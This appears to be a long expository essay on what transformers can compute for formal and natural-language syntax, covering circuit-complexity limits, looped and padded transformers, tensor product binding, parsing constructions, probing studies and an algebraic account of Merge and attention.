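((T ∨ F) ∧ (T ∨ T)) ∧ (F ∨ T)

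The task is to accept the formulas that evaluate to true, which form a context-free language. A grammar for it needs one category for true formulas and one for false ones, with rules such as "a true formula can be two true formulas joined by ∧". Here the three innermost brackets all evaluate to T, then the left half does, then the whole formula. Matching the brackets shows which parts belong together, but the value of each part still depends on the values of the parts inside it, just as the category of a phrase in a sentence depends on the categories of the words and phrases that make it up.

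A balanced formula with a thousand symbols needs about ten such rounds, and one with a million needs about twenty. A lopsided formula may nest almost as deeply as it is long, but log N rounds are still enough if the computer works out in advance how each outer part depends on an inner part it has not yet evaluated. So the problem is in NC1. Every other problem in NC1 can be translated into it by simple means, so if fixed-depth threshold circuits could evaluate all formulas, TC0 and NC1 would be equal.

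A language can be this hard without nesting. In one example, a ball starts under one of five cups, and each letter of an alphabet stands for a way of rearranging the cups. The language contains the strings that leave the ball under the first cup. It is regular, because a machine can recognize it with five states, one for each position of the ball. Yet a theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s shows that it is as hard as the formulas. With four cups, a threshold circuit of fixed depth could recognize it. The Chomsky hierarchy thus does not rank languages by how hard they are for a transformer. A fixed-depth network can recognize nested brackets, which are context-free, but probably cannot recognize some regular languages, which are lower in the hierarchy.

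### How secure the limit is

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls the separation of TC0 from NC1 "widely believed", but it remains unproven, and mathematicians seem far from a proof. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that they have no explicit lower bounds for threshold circuits beyond a small constant depth. Even for two-layer threshold circuits, the best lower bounds stayed below N² gates for a decade until Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) improved them in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*.

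AI systems proved several famous conjectures in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not this one. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a list of theorems from an unreleased OpenAI model as of 7 October, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture but nothing that separates the two classes. In November Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, that this result does not imply the corresponding separation for Boolean circuits.

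If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, the formulas and the cups would no longer be obstacles. Some context-free languages might still be obstacles, because the hardest of them belong to a class that contains NC1 and is probably larger.

### Earlier results on nesting

In 2020, before theorists had worked out the comparison with circuits, Michael Hahn proved that self-attention cannot recognise nested brackets of two kinds unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input. This does not contradict the counting method, because Hahn's assumptions were different. One of his proofs concerned hard attention that picks a single token, which rules out counting by averages. The other concerned softmax attention under conditions that limit how fast the network's output can change. Under those conditions, the effect of changing one symbol among N shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the network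 cannot keep a fixed margin between strings it should accept and those it should reject. The counting method works with a shrinking margin, because log N bits are enough to distinguish averages that differ by 1/N.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues replied in 2021 by limiting the depth of nesting instead of the length of the string, arguing that sentences nest only a few levels deep. They built a hard-attention network with D + 1 layers that recognises brackets nested at most D deep. Each of the first D layers in effect removes the innermost remaining pairs, and the last checks that nothing is left. They also showed that two layers of softmax attention are enough to generate such strings. The networks they trained on these languages handled strings longer than those in training almost perfectly.

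### Repeating layers and adding blank tokens

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times. If the number of repetitions grows with log N, the network can evaluate formulas and recognize all regular languages. Context-free grammars in general also require more memory, because the network must check many possible phrases at once. Theorists provide this memory by padding the end of the input with blank tokens. Each blank token gets its own vector, where the network can store an intermediate result.

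Jerad and colleagues use both devices to recognise every context-free language. Their construction checks whether each stretch of words can form a phrase of a given category. A standard parser does this by working up from the smallest phrases, which can take about as many rounds as there are words when a sentence is deeply nested.

To save rounds, the construction also checks phrases with a hole in them. In "the cat the dog chased died", one part of the network can check that "the cat ... died" is a sentence if a relative clause fills the hole, without waiting for another part to check that "the dog chased" is a relative clause. (The hole is a bookkeeping device, unrelated to the gaps that movement leaves.) Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces no more than half as large as the whole, so choosing the holes well halves the problem each time, and the number of rounds grows only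 with log N.

This requires about N⁶ padding tokens. A phrase with a hole has four endpoints, two for the phrase and two for the hole, so there are about N⁴ candidates, and each can split at any of about N² smaller phrases. Grammars that give each string at most one structure need much less padding. The last column shows the padding for a sentence of 20 words, ignoring constant factors.

| Context-free languages | Loops | Padding | At N = 20 |
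|---|---|---|---|
| All | log N | N⁶ | 64,000,000 |
| Unambiguous (at most one structure per string) | (log N)² | N³ | 8,000 |
| Unambiguous and linear (at most one category on the right of each rule) | log N | N² | 400 |

These figures assume that some attention heads can attend to later tokens. If none can, as in a language model, the constructions need another factor of N.

The reduction in resources for unambiguous grammars does not apply straightforwardly to English. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two structures, one in which the man has the telescope and one in which the speaker uses it, so a grammar that assigns both is ambiguous. Another grammar might generate the same strings with one structure each, but a network built from it would miss one of the readings even though it accepted the right strings.

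These networks compute more than whether a string is grammatical. In the construction for unambiguous grammars, each candidate phrase has a padding token that records whether the phrase is possible, so an investigator could read the possible phrases off the network's vectors. However, someone designed the network to store them there. Representing trees in the vectors of an ordinary transformer, without so much padding, is a separate problem.

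Jerad and colleagues also trained classifiers on six languages and compared a fixed-depth transformer with one that loops about log N times and one that also has padding proportional to N. They report the best accuracy from five training runs, in percent:

| Language | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| Brackets of one kind | 85 | 86 | 86 |
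| Brackets of two kinds | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True formulas, usual notation | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| True formulas, operators last | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The largest gain, 8 points, came on formulas that put the operator after its two parts (T F ∨ instead of T ∨ F), the notation for which Jerad and colleagues proved that looping suffices without padding. The other gains are small, and since only the best of five runs is available, differences of one or two points may be chance. The padding was also far below N⁶, so the experiment did not test the general construction. A more telling result is that the fixed-depth network reached only 90 percent on a's followed by equally many b's. The right matrices would let such a network recognise this language perfectly, but training did not find them.

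### Exact classes

A limit shows only what a transformer cannot do. To match transformers with circuit classes exactly, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, allow padding up to any fixed power of N. They need one further condition, that each token's vector has at least about log N bits in total, because otherwise the network could not tell the positions apart. The results are:

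| Number of layers | Fixed precision | Precision growing with log N |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | AC0 | TC0 |
| A block looped about log N times | AC1 | TC1 |
| A block looped about (log N)^d times | ACd | TCd |

The AC classes have the same depths as the TC classes but lack threshold gates. The difference matters most in the first row. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s, without assuming any conjecture, that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether the number of 1s in a string is even, which a two-state machine can do. A fixed-depth transformer with fixed precision therefore fails on some regular languages, and it also fails on brackets of unlimited depth, which require counting.

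Making the vectors longer doesn't make up for fixed precision, even if their length grows as a power of N. Softmax and averaging hard attention are equally powerful in this setting, and precision beyond log N adds no power. Svete and colleagues show that a network with log N separate layers has the same power as one that repeats a single block, though the separate layers require storing far more parameters. They conjecture that without padding, a transformer of reasonable size cannot compute everything in its class.

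In practice, looping has had mixed results. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that use it, describes a comparison between a 12-layer block applied twice and an ordinary 24-layer network, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but predicted text slightly worse (a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, where lower is better). A block applied exactly twice still has a fixed depth, so the limit still applies to this kind of looping.

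### Writing out the steps

Most current models can also compute for longer by writing intermediate results as text before answering, which researchers call chain of thought. Each new token passes through all the layers again and can build on everything before it. For the five cups, the model could write down where the ball is after each shuffle. Every step is then a simple lookup, and the last line gives the answer.

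Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed how much a log-precision transformer gains from generating intermediate tokens before it answers. For an input of length N, about log N intermediate tokens add little power. A number proportional to N is enough to recognize every regular language. With polynomially many, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, including parsing with any context-free grammar.

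The drawback of chain of thought is that its steps run one after another. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compare it with models that fill in many tokens at once. In their example, an arithmetic expression takes eleven steps one at a time, but three if the model evaluates independent parts together. They prove that the parallel models need only about log N steps for regular languages, where N is the input length.

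A transformer can compute more if it generates intermediate steps before answering, because a model that predicts the next word directly is limited to the computation its layers can perform.

### Beyond context-free grammars

Shieber's proof that Swiss German is not context-free rests on the pattern aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ. This pattern is no harder for a transformer than brackets are. The network has to check that the letters come in the right order, with as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. It can do this by counting with a fixed number of layers.

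The exact complexity classes also cover whole grammar formalisms above the context-free class, which the theorem of Jerad and colleagues does not. Complexity theorists have shown that the languages of tree-adjoining grammars, and of a larger family called multiple context-free grammars, lie within AC1, so a transformer with about log N loops and enough padding can recognise them. The result also applies to standard Minimalist Grammars, the formal version of Merge-based syntax that Edward Stabler introduced in 1997, because they generate exactly the same string languages as multiple context-free grammars. Chomsky's own theory does not yet restrict Merge precisely enough for anyone to prove such a theorem about it.

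Tree-adjoining grammars could require far more resources than context-free grammars, because their phrases can wrap around other material and so have four endpoints instead of two. The count that gives N⁶ for context-free grammars would then give N¹². Chain of thought is also enough in principle, because computers can parse with any of these grammars in polynomial time.

### What the limit means for human language

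The theorems describe what happens as N grows without limit, so they do not predict the length at which a given network will fail. The logarithm grows very slowly. If one round of formula evaluation took five layers, a model with 96 layers could run 19 rounds, enough for a balanced formula of half a million symbols. For a sentence of 20 words, the number of layers is unlikely to be the obstacle. The general construction's 64 million blank tokens are a more serious obstacle, although a particular language may not need them.

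People also nest clauses much less deeply than the theorems allow. In a 2007 study of 119 examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages, the linguist Fred Karlsson found at most three levels in writing and almost no multiple centre-embedding in speech. He found no examples like "the cat the dog the man owned chased died", in which each noun is the object of the next clause. At a maximum depth of three, the network that Yao and colleagues designed would need four layers to handle the brackets.

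Limiting the depth of centre-embedding makes a context-free language regular, but that doesn't guarantee a transformer can compute it, because the language of the five cups is regular too. Clauses can still pile up without limit at the end of a sentence, as in "she said that he thought that they knew ...". If each added clause rearranged five possibilities as the letters rearrange the cups, a fixed-depth network would probably fail on long sentences even without centre-embedding. Linguists know of no human language with such a rule, so the regular languages that are hardest for transformers seem not to be human languages.

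Generative linguists reply that Karlsson's ceiling is a limit on performance. A speaker who gives up on a deeply nested sentence can work it out with time and a pencil, much as someone who knows how to multiply may need paper for large numbers. A grammar with the ceiling built in would also need separate rules for a relative clause in a main clause, a relative clause inside that one, and so on, although English forms them all in the same way.

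This reply has some force against networks like the one Yao and colleagues designed, which needs another layer, with its own copy of the matching rule, for each further level of nesting. It has less force against counting, which handles brackets of any depth with one rule, and against looped transformers. A looped transformer stores its rules once, and the number of repetitions limits only how far it can apply them, which is close to Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Chain of thought is the nearest equivalent of the pencil. If a model misjudged a deeply nested sentence when answering at once but parsed it correctly after writing out the steps, a generative linguist who excuses the same failure in a human speaker would have a reason to excuse it in the model.

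## How can vectors and attention encode a syntax tree?

Ordinary language models have only one vector per token, without the millions of blank tokens in which padded networks can store phrases. To represent a syntax tree in those vectors, a model needs a way to encode nested structure as numbers, and its layers must be able to compute that encoding from the words.

### Binding words to positions

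The simplest way to combine several words into one vector is to add their vectors, but addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same sum. Smolensky (1990) solved this problem in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He describes a structure as a set of positions, called roles, and the items that occupy them, called fillers. In the phrase "the child", "the" fills the left branch and "child" the right branch. Every filler and every role has a vector.

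To bind a filler to its role, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result is a table of products called the tensor product, written ⊗. Adding the tables for all the pairs gives the code for the whole structure:

code = filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂ + ...

As an example with invented numbers, let "the" be (1, 2), "child" (3, 1), the left branch (1, 0) and the right branch (1, 1). Each binding is a table with two rows, one for each number in the word's vector:

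| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| "the" ⊗ left | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| "child" ⊗ right | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Sum | 4, 3 | 3, 1 |

Swapping the two words changes the sum to a matrix with top row (4, 1) and bottom row (3, 2), whereas adding the word vectors alone gives (4, 3) in either order.

The words can also be recovered from the sum. Each role has an unbinding vector, whose dot product with that role's vector is 1 and with every other role's vector is 0. The left branch's unbinding vector is (1, −1). Its dot products with the two rows of the sum are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (1, 2), the vector for "the". The right branch's unbinding vector is (0, 1), which gives (3, 1), the vector for "child".

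Smolensky proved that this recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two such roles. With more roles, the recovered filler is mixed with others, and the error grows with the overlap between the role vectors. A network that stores too much this way therefore loses accuracy gradually.

The method represents nesting by letting the code for "the child" itself be a filler, for example as the left branch of "the child sleeps". The code grows with each level of nesting. If role vectors have two numbers and word vectors have 512, it doubles at every level, so a word ten levels down needs 512 × 2¹⁰, or about half a million numbers. *Vector symbolic architectures for context-free grammars* (2020) encodes parse trees with roles for the left daughter, the right daughter and the mother, and finds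 that unlimited recursion requires a space with infinitely many dimensions. A real network has to limit the depth or compress the code into fewer numbers and accept some leakage. *Geometric representations for minimalist grammars* (2011) extends the method beyond context-free grammars to the formal version of Merge-based syntax. Merge builds unordered sets, however, so "left" and "right" would be arbitrary labels for the two members.

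Tensor products can store a syntax tree once each word's position in the tree is known. The transformer's layers have to work out those positions from the string of words, a task called parsing.

### One layer for each level of the tree

Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, set a transformer's weights by hand so that it parses a text while predicting the next word. Their grammars have trees of a fixed depth d, which means that every path from the sentence down to a word takes d steps. (Extra categories with a single daughter can lengthen the shorter branches.) The following toy grammar, with d = 3, illustrates the idea:

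- S → NP VG NP
- NP → D N
- VG → V
- D → the, a
- N → child, dog
- V → sees

Suppose the text so far is "the child sees the". The network proceeds as follows:

1. The first layer looks up the category of each word: D, N, V, D.
2. In the second layer, attention at "child" collects the categories of "the" and "child". The feedforward network, which stores the rules as a look-up table, matches D N to NP and writes NP into the vector at "child". In the same way, it writes VG at "sees". It writes no phrase at the last "the", because that noun phrase is unfinished.
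3. In the third layer, attention at the last "the" collects NP from "child" and VG from "sees". The vector there now records a finished NP, a finished VG and a D that is waiting for a noun.
4. Further feedforward layers work back down the tree. After NP VG the sentence needs an NP, an NP that has begun with D needs an N, and an N can be "child" or "dog". Those two words get nearly all the probability.

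The theorem guarantees that the total probability of words that can't come next can be made as small as one likes, but not that the words that can come next get the right probabilities. Klein doubted that later positions could carry information about the whole tree so far, but he overlooked the mechanism in Step 3.

Each level of the tree has its own coordinate in the vector. In the toy grammar, the first coordinate is for words, the second for word categories and the third for phrases. Different numbers in a coordinate represent different categories at that level. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so the lower levels stay in place while the network fills in the higher ones. An investigator could therefore find out which phrase ends at a word by reading one coordinate.

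Attention in this construction is much simpler than in a real language model. The weights depend only on the positions of the tokens, so a head at the fifth word always attends to the same earlier words. This works for the toy grammar because all its trees have the same shape. If the grammar also allowed subjects like "the tall child", the verb would sometimes be the fourth word, and the head would attend to the wrong position. Nandakumar and colleagues therefore give every possible tree shape its own attention head in each layer and its own block of coordinates, and the network processes all the shapes in parallel.

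The table shows the size of the network for a grammar with c tree shapes, at most M rules per level and at most B parts per phrase. In the toy grammar, c = 1, M = 5 and B = 3.

| Component | Size | Toy grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer layers | d | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | c | 1 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | c × d | 3 |
| Neurons in each layer's feedforward network | M | 5 |
| Extra feedforward layers at the end | 5d + 7 | 22 |
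| Neurons in each extra layer, at most | 4cBM² | 300 |

The number of layers grows with the depth of the tree, not with the length of the sentence. If every phrase has three parts, a tree of depth 10 covers 59,049 words, and the network needs 10 transformer layers and 57 feedforward layers. A finite-state machine for such a grammar could need a number of states that grows exponentially with the depth.

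A large number of possible tree shapes can cancel this advantage. If every phrase can have two or three parts, there are 12 shapes with two levels of branching, 1,872 with three and about 6.6 billion with four. Nandakumar and colleagues concede that their bounds are not tight for real text such as the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists annotated with trees. They also require all the rules for a category to have the same number of parts, so "the child" and "the tall child" would need different noun phrase categories.

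Their theorem also excludes recursion. No category may contain itself, so a clause inside a clause needs its own copy of the clause category and its rules, the kind of duplication generative linguists object to. Every language the theorem covers is finite, so the result concerns how compact a network can be, not whether one exists.

The theorem assumes fixed attention weights. Nandakumar and colleagues argue that standard attention could imitate these weights by computing queries and keys from position codes alone, using heads whose size grows with the maximum text length. But standard attention can also use the content of the tokens, for example to find the end of the previous phrase wherever it is. A network that did this might not need a separate head for each tree shape, though the theorem doesn't cover such networks.

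### Computing the probabilities of phrases

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, 2023) constructed a transformer that handles any probabilistic context-free grammar, including recursive ones, for sentences up to a fixed length. It runs the inside-outside algorithm, a standard method from 1979 for computing how likely each possible phrase in a sentence is.

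The inside probability of a category for a stretch of words is the probability that the category produces exactly those words. In the small grammar for "sincerity may frighten the boy", with the invented probabilities used earlier, a noun phrase produces "the boy" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The outside probability, 0.2 here, covers the rest of the sentence around that phrase. Their product, 0.06, is the probability of generating the sentence with "the boy" as a noun phrase. When a sentence has several possible trees, comparing these products shows which phrases are most likely.

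For a category A and the words from i to j, the algorithm builds the inside probability from those of shorter stretches:

inside(A, i to j) = Σ p(A → B C) × inside(B, i to k) × inside(C, k+1 to j)

The sum runs over all pairs of categories B and C and all places k where the phrase could divide. In the transformer, each token's vector stores the inside probabilities of the stretches that begin or end there, so the vector at word i contains those of the possible left parts and the vector at word j contains those of the possible right parts. The dot product of a query and a key can compute the sum, with the rule probabilities built into the head's matrices. Each category has its own head, and each layer handles stretches one word longer than the layer before. Further layers compute the outside probabilities, which brings the total to 2L − 1 layers. Instead of softmax, the construction uses a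 simpler function that sets negative scores to zero.

This network would be huge. Zhao and colleagues took a grammar of English with 1,600 categories from the Penn Treebank, where sentences average about 25 words. A sentence of that length would need 1,600 heads per layer, vectors of 80,000 numbers and about 50 layers. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, has 12 heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers.

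A smaller version drops most of the categories and compresses the rest into 15 heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues scored its trees by F1, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. On Treebank sentences, the exact algorithm scored 78.8 and the version with 15 heads scored 71.3, while a parser that always branches to the right scores below 40. Approximate parsing needs about as many heads per layer as BERT has. But the number of layers still grows with sentence length, to 51 for 25 words, so the construction does not explain how a 12-layer network could parse.

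### What training finds

Constructions like these prove that a transformer can represent hierarchical structure in its vectors, but not that training ever produces weights that do so. Good predictions don't prove that training does this either, because a network might predict well by some other means.

Zhao and colleagues proved that if a text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar, the inside-outside parsing algorithm makes the best possible predictions of a missing word. Training a network to predict missing words therefore favours any method that makes the same predictions, though the network could reach them by different steps.

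To see what models learn in training, Zhao and colleagues generated text from their English grammar and trained models like BERT on it. The text was grammatical but meaningless, so the models could not use meaning as a clue. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's vectors, to recover the trees. With a linear probe on a model with 12 layers and 12 heads, the trees scored an F1 of 71.3, against 81.6 for the exact algorithm on the same kind of text. Vectors from before the first layer gave an F1 below 41. A slightly more powerful probe estimated the probabilities that the inside-outside algorithm assigns to stretches of words. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the true values for stretches of two words and 0.77 for stretches of ten, so the models' information about long phrases was less exact.

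Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied models that predict the next symbol, as most of today's language models do. They designed artificial grammars that are hard to parse, with seven-level trees and strings of up to 729 symbols. In the hardest of their main grammars, every level between the root and the symbols has three categories, each phrase has two or three parts, and the strings use only the symbols 1, 2 and 3. It is therefore hard to tell from a short stretch of symbols where a phrase ends. The grammar generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings, with a median length of 247.

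They trained networks the size of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 86 million parameters, on 4.9 billion symbols. The training data contained only strings, without their trees, and almost no string occurred twice. After training, the networks could usually continue a new string according to the grammar. A linear probe then predicted, for each symbol, the category above it at each level of the tree. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for the hardest grammar. The rotary version replaces GPT-2's original position encoding with one in which attention uses the distance between tokens.

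| Level of the tree | Original design | Rotary version | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the symbols | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| Next level up | 97.6 | 97.7 | 49.9 |
| Middle | 94.3 | 95.2 | 44.6 |
| Next level up | 88.4 | 93.3 | 59.1 |
| Just below the root | 85.9 | 94.2 | 68.6 |

A probe can get many answers right from the symbols alone, so its score on a trained network has to be compared with its score on an untrained one. Training adds about 50 points in the middle of the tree but only 17 to 26 just below the root. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once, so differences of a point or two between designs mean little.

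This probe could draw on the whole string, including later symbols. A narrower probe that used only the last symbol of each phrase and its immediate neighbours could still identify the phrase's category. Nandakumar and colleagues' construction also stores each phrase's category at the end of the phrase. To join two neighbouring phrases into a larger one, a network has to look up the category at the end of the first phrase from the end of the second. The attention patterns are consistent with this. After Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the effect of distance, the last symbol of a phrase attended most strongly to the ends of the nearest other phrases. They conclude that the networks largely imitate dynamic programming, the textbook method of building long phrases from stored shorter ones, but they could not tell which of its many versions a network uses.

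Nandakumar and colleagues' theorem does not explain these experiments, although they present it as a theoretical framework for them. The artificial grammars let one category have both two-part and three-part rules, which the theorem does not allow. Splitting the categories would fix that, but the network would then have to be impossibly wide because there are so many tree shapes. Zhao and colleagues' construction would need 493 layers for a string of 247 symbols. A trained network with 12 layers must be using a more compact method than either, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, and nobody has yet described that method.

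An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li suggests that a network can learn artificial grammars with fixed attention. Each head in their network took a plain average of a set number of preceding symbols, from 1 to 255, whatever those symbols were. The network learned the harder grammars better than the original GPT-2 design did, and the probe was 93.5 percent accurate just below the root. But networks with fixed attention do much worse on real text, so artificial grammars probably understate how much natural language depends on attention to content.

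A probe shows that a network's vectors contain information about the tree, but not that the network uses it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested for use directly, but on a much simpler structure. They trained several types of network, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. One type of transformer had to pack the whole list into a single vector. The team, which included Smolensky, then replaced the part of each network that encodes the list with a tensor product formula, in which each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. The rest of the network still gave the fully correct answer at least 97 percent of the time, on average, for every type of network and task.

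They also edited the vectors. Subtracting the code for "Z in third place" from the vector for the list Q, M, Z and adding the code for "U in third place" should make a copying network write Q, M, U. These edits almost always worked, so the networks do rely on bindings like the ones Smolensky described, which they learned from examples. But a network that binds letters to positions in a list need not bind words to positions in a tree. When McCoy and colleagues examined the vectors that large language models produce at the end of a sentence, roles based on word order fitted the vectors better than roles based on syntax.

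## Is attention compatible with the algebra of Merge?

Marcolli, Berwick and Chomsky (2023), in *Syntax-Semantics Interface*, start from the theory of Merge, whereas work on tensor products and parsing layers starts from a network and examines what its vectors can contain. They argue that attention fits into the algebra they use to describe Merge and its link to meaning, so transformers have "no intrinsic incompatibility" with generative syntax at this level. They were answering claims that language models disprove generative linguistics. The argument also appears in their book *Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge* (MIT Press, 2025). Attention does fit, but the algebra imposes so few conditions that random weights would fit as well.

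### Merge as an algebra

An algebra is a system of objects that can be added and multiplied like numbers. Here the objects are the workspaces on which Merge operates. Each word or phrase in a workspace is a tree in which every branching point has two unordered branches.

Multiplying two workspaces pools their trees. For example, [{the, cat}] times [sleeps] is [{the, cat}, sleeps], which still contains two separate trees, whereas merging would join them into one. Adding workspaces only lists them as alternatives, and the sum is left in the form "this one plus that one".

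A further operation, the coproduct, takes a tree apart in every permitted way and lists the results as a sum. Each result pairs the part taken out with the part left over. These are the results for {{the, cat}, sleeps} when a single part comes out:

| Taken out | Left over, gap closed | Left over, gap marked |
|---|---|---|
| the | {cat, sleeps} | {{t, cat}, sleeps} |
| cat | {the, sleeps} | {{the, t}, sleeps} |
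| sleeps | {the, cat} | {{the, cat}, t} |
| {the, cat} | sleeps | {t, sleeps} |

The full sum also includes taking out several parts at once, the whole tree, or nothing. The t in the last column is an empty leaf that linguists call a trace. Marcolli and colleagues prefer to close the gap when describing how syntax builds sentences and to mark it when describing interpretation, because a listener has to know where a moved phrase came from.

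Merge then takes four steps:

1. The coproduct lists the parts that can come out of the workspace.
2. A selection step keeps the result in which the two objects to be merged have come out.
3. A joining step puts those two under a new root.
4. The product pools the new tree with whatever was left over.

External Merge selects two whole trees. For Internal Merge, the coproduct takes a phrase out of a tree, such as {the, apple} in "The apple was eaten", and Merge joins it to the remainder, {was, {eaten, t}}. An algebra with a suitable coproduct and an operation called the antipode, which in this case follows from the product and coproduct, is called a Hopf algebra. Physicists use similar Hopf algebras for diagrams that describe particle interactions.

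In the paper that introduced the algebra, Marcolli and colleagues used a counting argument to show that a Merge that joined three or more objects at a time would miss some structures that binary Merge builds and produce others that it doesn't. The algebra's selection step can also take a phrase from inside one tree and join it to a different tree, which linguists call Sideward Merge. Marcolli and Skigin's *Merge on Workspaces as Hopf Algebra Markov Chain* (2025) treats repeated merging as a random process and finds that Sideward Merge prevents it from settling on a single complete tree. The efficiency principles that linguists usually propose to restrict Merge don't solve this problem, but an additional principle based on entropy does.

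### Heads, characters and consistency

Head functions help connect the trees to attention. A head function chooses one word, the head, for every phrase in a tree. If the head of a phrase lies inside a smaller phrase within it, that word must also be the head of the smaller phrase. For {{the, cat}, sleeps} there are four head functions. If "sleeps" is the head of the sentence, the head of {the, cat} can be either "the" or "cat". If the head of the sentence is "the" or "cat", the same word must be the head of {the, cat}. In the traditional analysis, "sleeps" is the head of the sentence and "cat" is the head of {the, cat}, though many generative linguists now treat "the" as the head of {the, cat}.

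When Merge joins two phrases that each have more than one word, there may be no good way to decide which phrase's head becomes the head of the whole tree. Marcolli and colleagues give subject and predicate as the standard example. They also say that sentences in real text always have a syntactic head, but they don't explain how this fits with the example.

A character maps the algebra to a simpler number system and preserves multiplication. If one tree has the value 0.6 and another 0.2, the workspace that contains both must have the value 0.12. Marcolli and colleagues think of a character as a first attempt to interpret syntax by giving each tree a truth value, a degree of plausibility or some other score.

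A first attempt may give a whole tree a value that doesn't agree with the values of its parts. To check for this, they borrow Birkhoff factorisation, a procedure physicists use to remove meaningless infinities from their calculations. Their simplest example comes from the linguist Paul Pietroski. "France is a republic" and "France is hexagonal" both make sense, but "France is a hexagonal republic" is odd, because a form of government has no shape. Suppose a character gives 1 to whatever has clear truth conditions and 0 to whatever does not. For each result of the coproduct, the procedure multiplies the value of the part taken out by the value of what is left. Taking out "hexagonal" leaves "France is a republic", and 1 × 1 = 1. The best result for the parts is therefore 1, but the whole sentence gets 0, so the problem comes from combining the parts.

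### Attention as a character

Marcolli and colleagues consider one attention head in a network like BERT, where each word can attend to words on both sides. They leave out word order, because Merge has none. Writing A(w, ℓ) for the weight that the word w gives to the word ℓ, and h(T) for the head of the tree T, they define

φ(T) = the largest A(h(T), ℓ) over all words ℓ in T

and set φ(T) to zero if T has no head. One finds the head of the tree, looks at how it distributes its attention over the words of the tree, and takes the largest weight. As an example, here are some invented weights for "the cat sleeps":

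| Attention from | to "the" | to "cat" | to "sleeps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleeps | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| cat | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The head of the whole tree is "sleeps", which attends most to "cat", so the tree has the value 0.7. The head of {the, cat} is "cat", and the larger of its weights on the two words in the phrase is 0.6. The value of "sleeps" alone is 0.2, the weight it gives to itself. Before the last Merge, the workspace [{the, cat}, sleeps] has the value 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, as the definition of a character requires. After it, the value is 0.7. The definition does not relate 0.12 to 0.7, because it concerns only products, and Merge is a different operation.

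To connect the attention weights with grammar, Marcolli and colleagues define attention-detectable relations. A relation such as "is the subject of" is exactly attention-detectable if, for some query and key matrices and some head function, the word that gets the most attention from the head stands in that relation to the head in every tree. It is approximately detectable if this holds for nearly all trees in a large collection. In the example, "sleeps" attends most to "cat", its subject, so this tree passes the test. Taken literally, the exact version is too strict for most relations, because "the cat" is also a tree with a head, and it contains no subject. The approximate version lets one choose a collection of trees that all have subjects.

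Marcolli and colleagues also propose finding where detection fails by computing the value a second time, counting only words that stand in the relation to the head. If "sleeps" gave 0.5 of its attention to "the" and 0.3 to "cat", the ordinary value would be 0.5 and the restricted one 0.3, so the attention would have peaked on the wrong word. As evidence that trained networks pass such tests for several relations, they cite experiments by Christopher Manning and others.

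The last step is to apply the factorisation to these values, with a threshold that replaces every value at or above it by 1 and leaves smaller values alone. With a threshold of 0.5, the calculation for the phrase {the, cat} runs as follows:

1. The phrase has the value 0.6, which the threshold raises to 1.
2. The remainder is {t, sleeps}. Its value is the largest weight that "sleeps" gives to a leaf of the remainder.
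3. The procedure multiplies the two numbers and selects the phrase if the product is as large as the value of the whole tree, 0.7. (It can never be larger, since the remainder offers "sleeps" no new words to attend to.)

The result depends on how one treats the trace. If t counts for nothing, the remainder has the value 0.2, the product is 0.2, and the procedure does not select "the cat". Marcolli and colleagues say that, for a phrase to be selected, the word that gets the most attention from the head of the larger phrase must lie outside the smaller one. This condition is strange, since one would expect a verb to attend to the main noun of its subject. "The cat" would qualify if "sleeps" attended mostly to itself. In an earlier example in the same paper, however, a trace can keep the value of the head of the extracted phrase. If t stands for "cat" here, the remainder has the value 0.7, the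 product is 0.7, and the procedure selects the phrase.

With this second treatment of the trace, one can compare the three trees that the words "the", "cat" and "sleeps" allow, always with "sleeps" as the head of any phrase that contains it:

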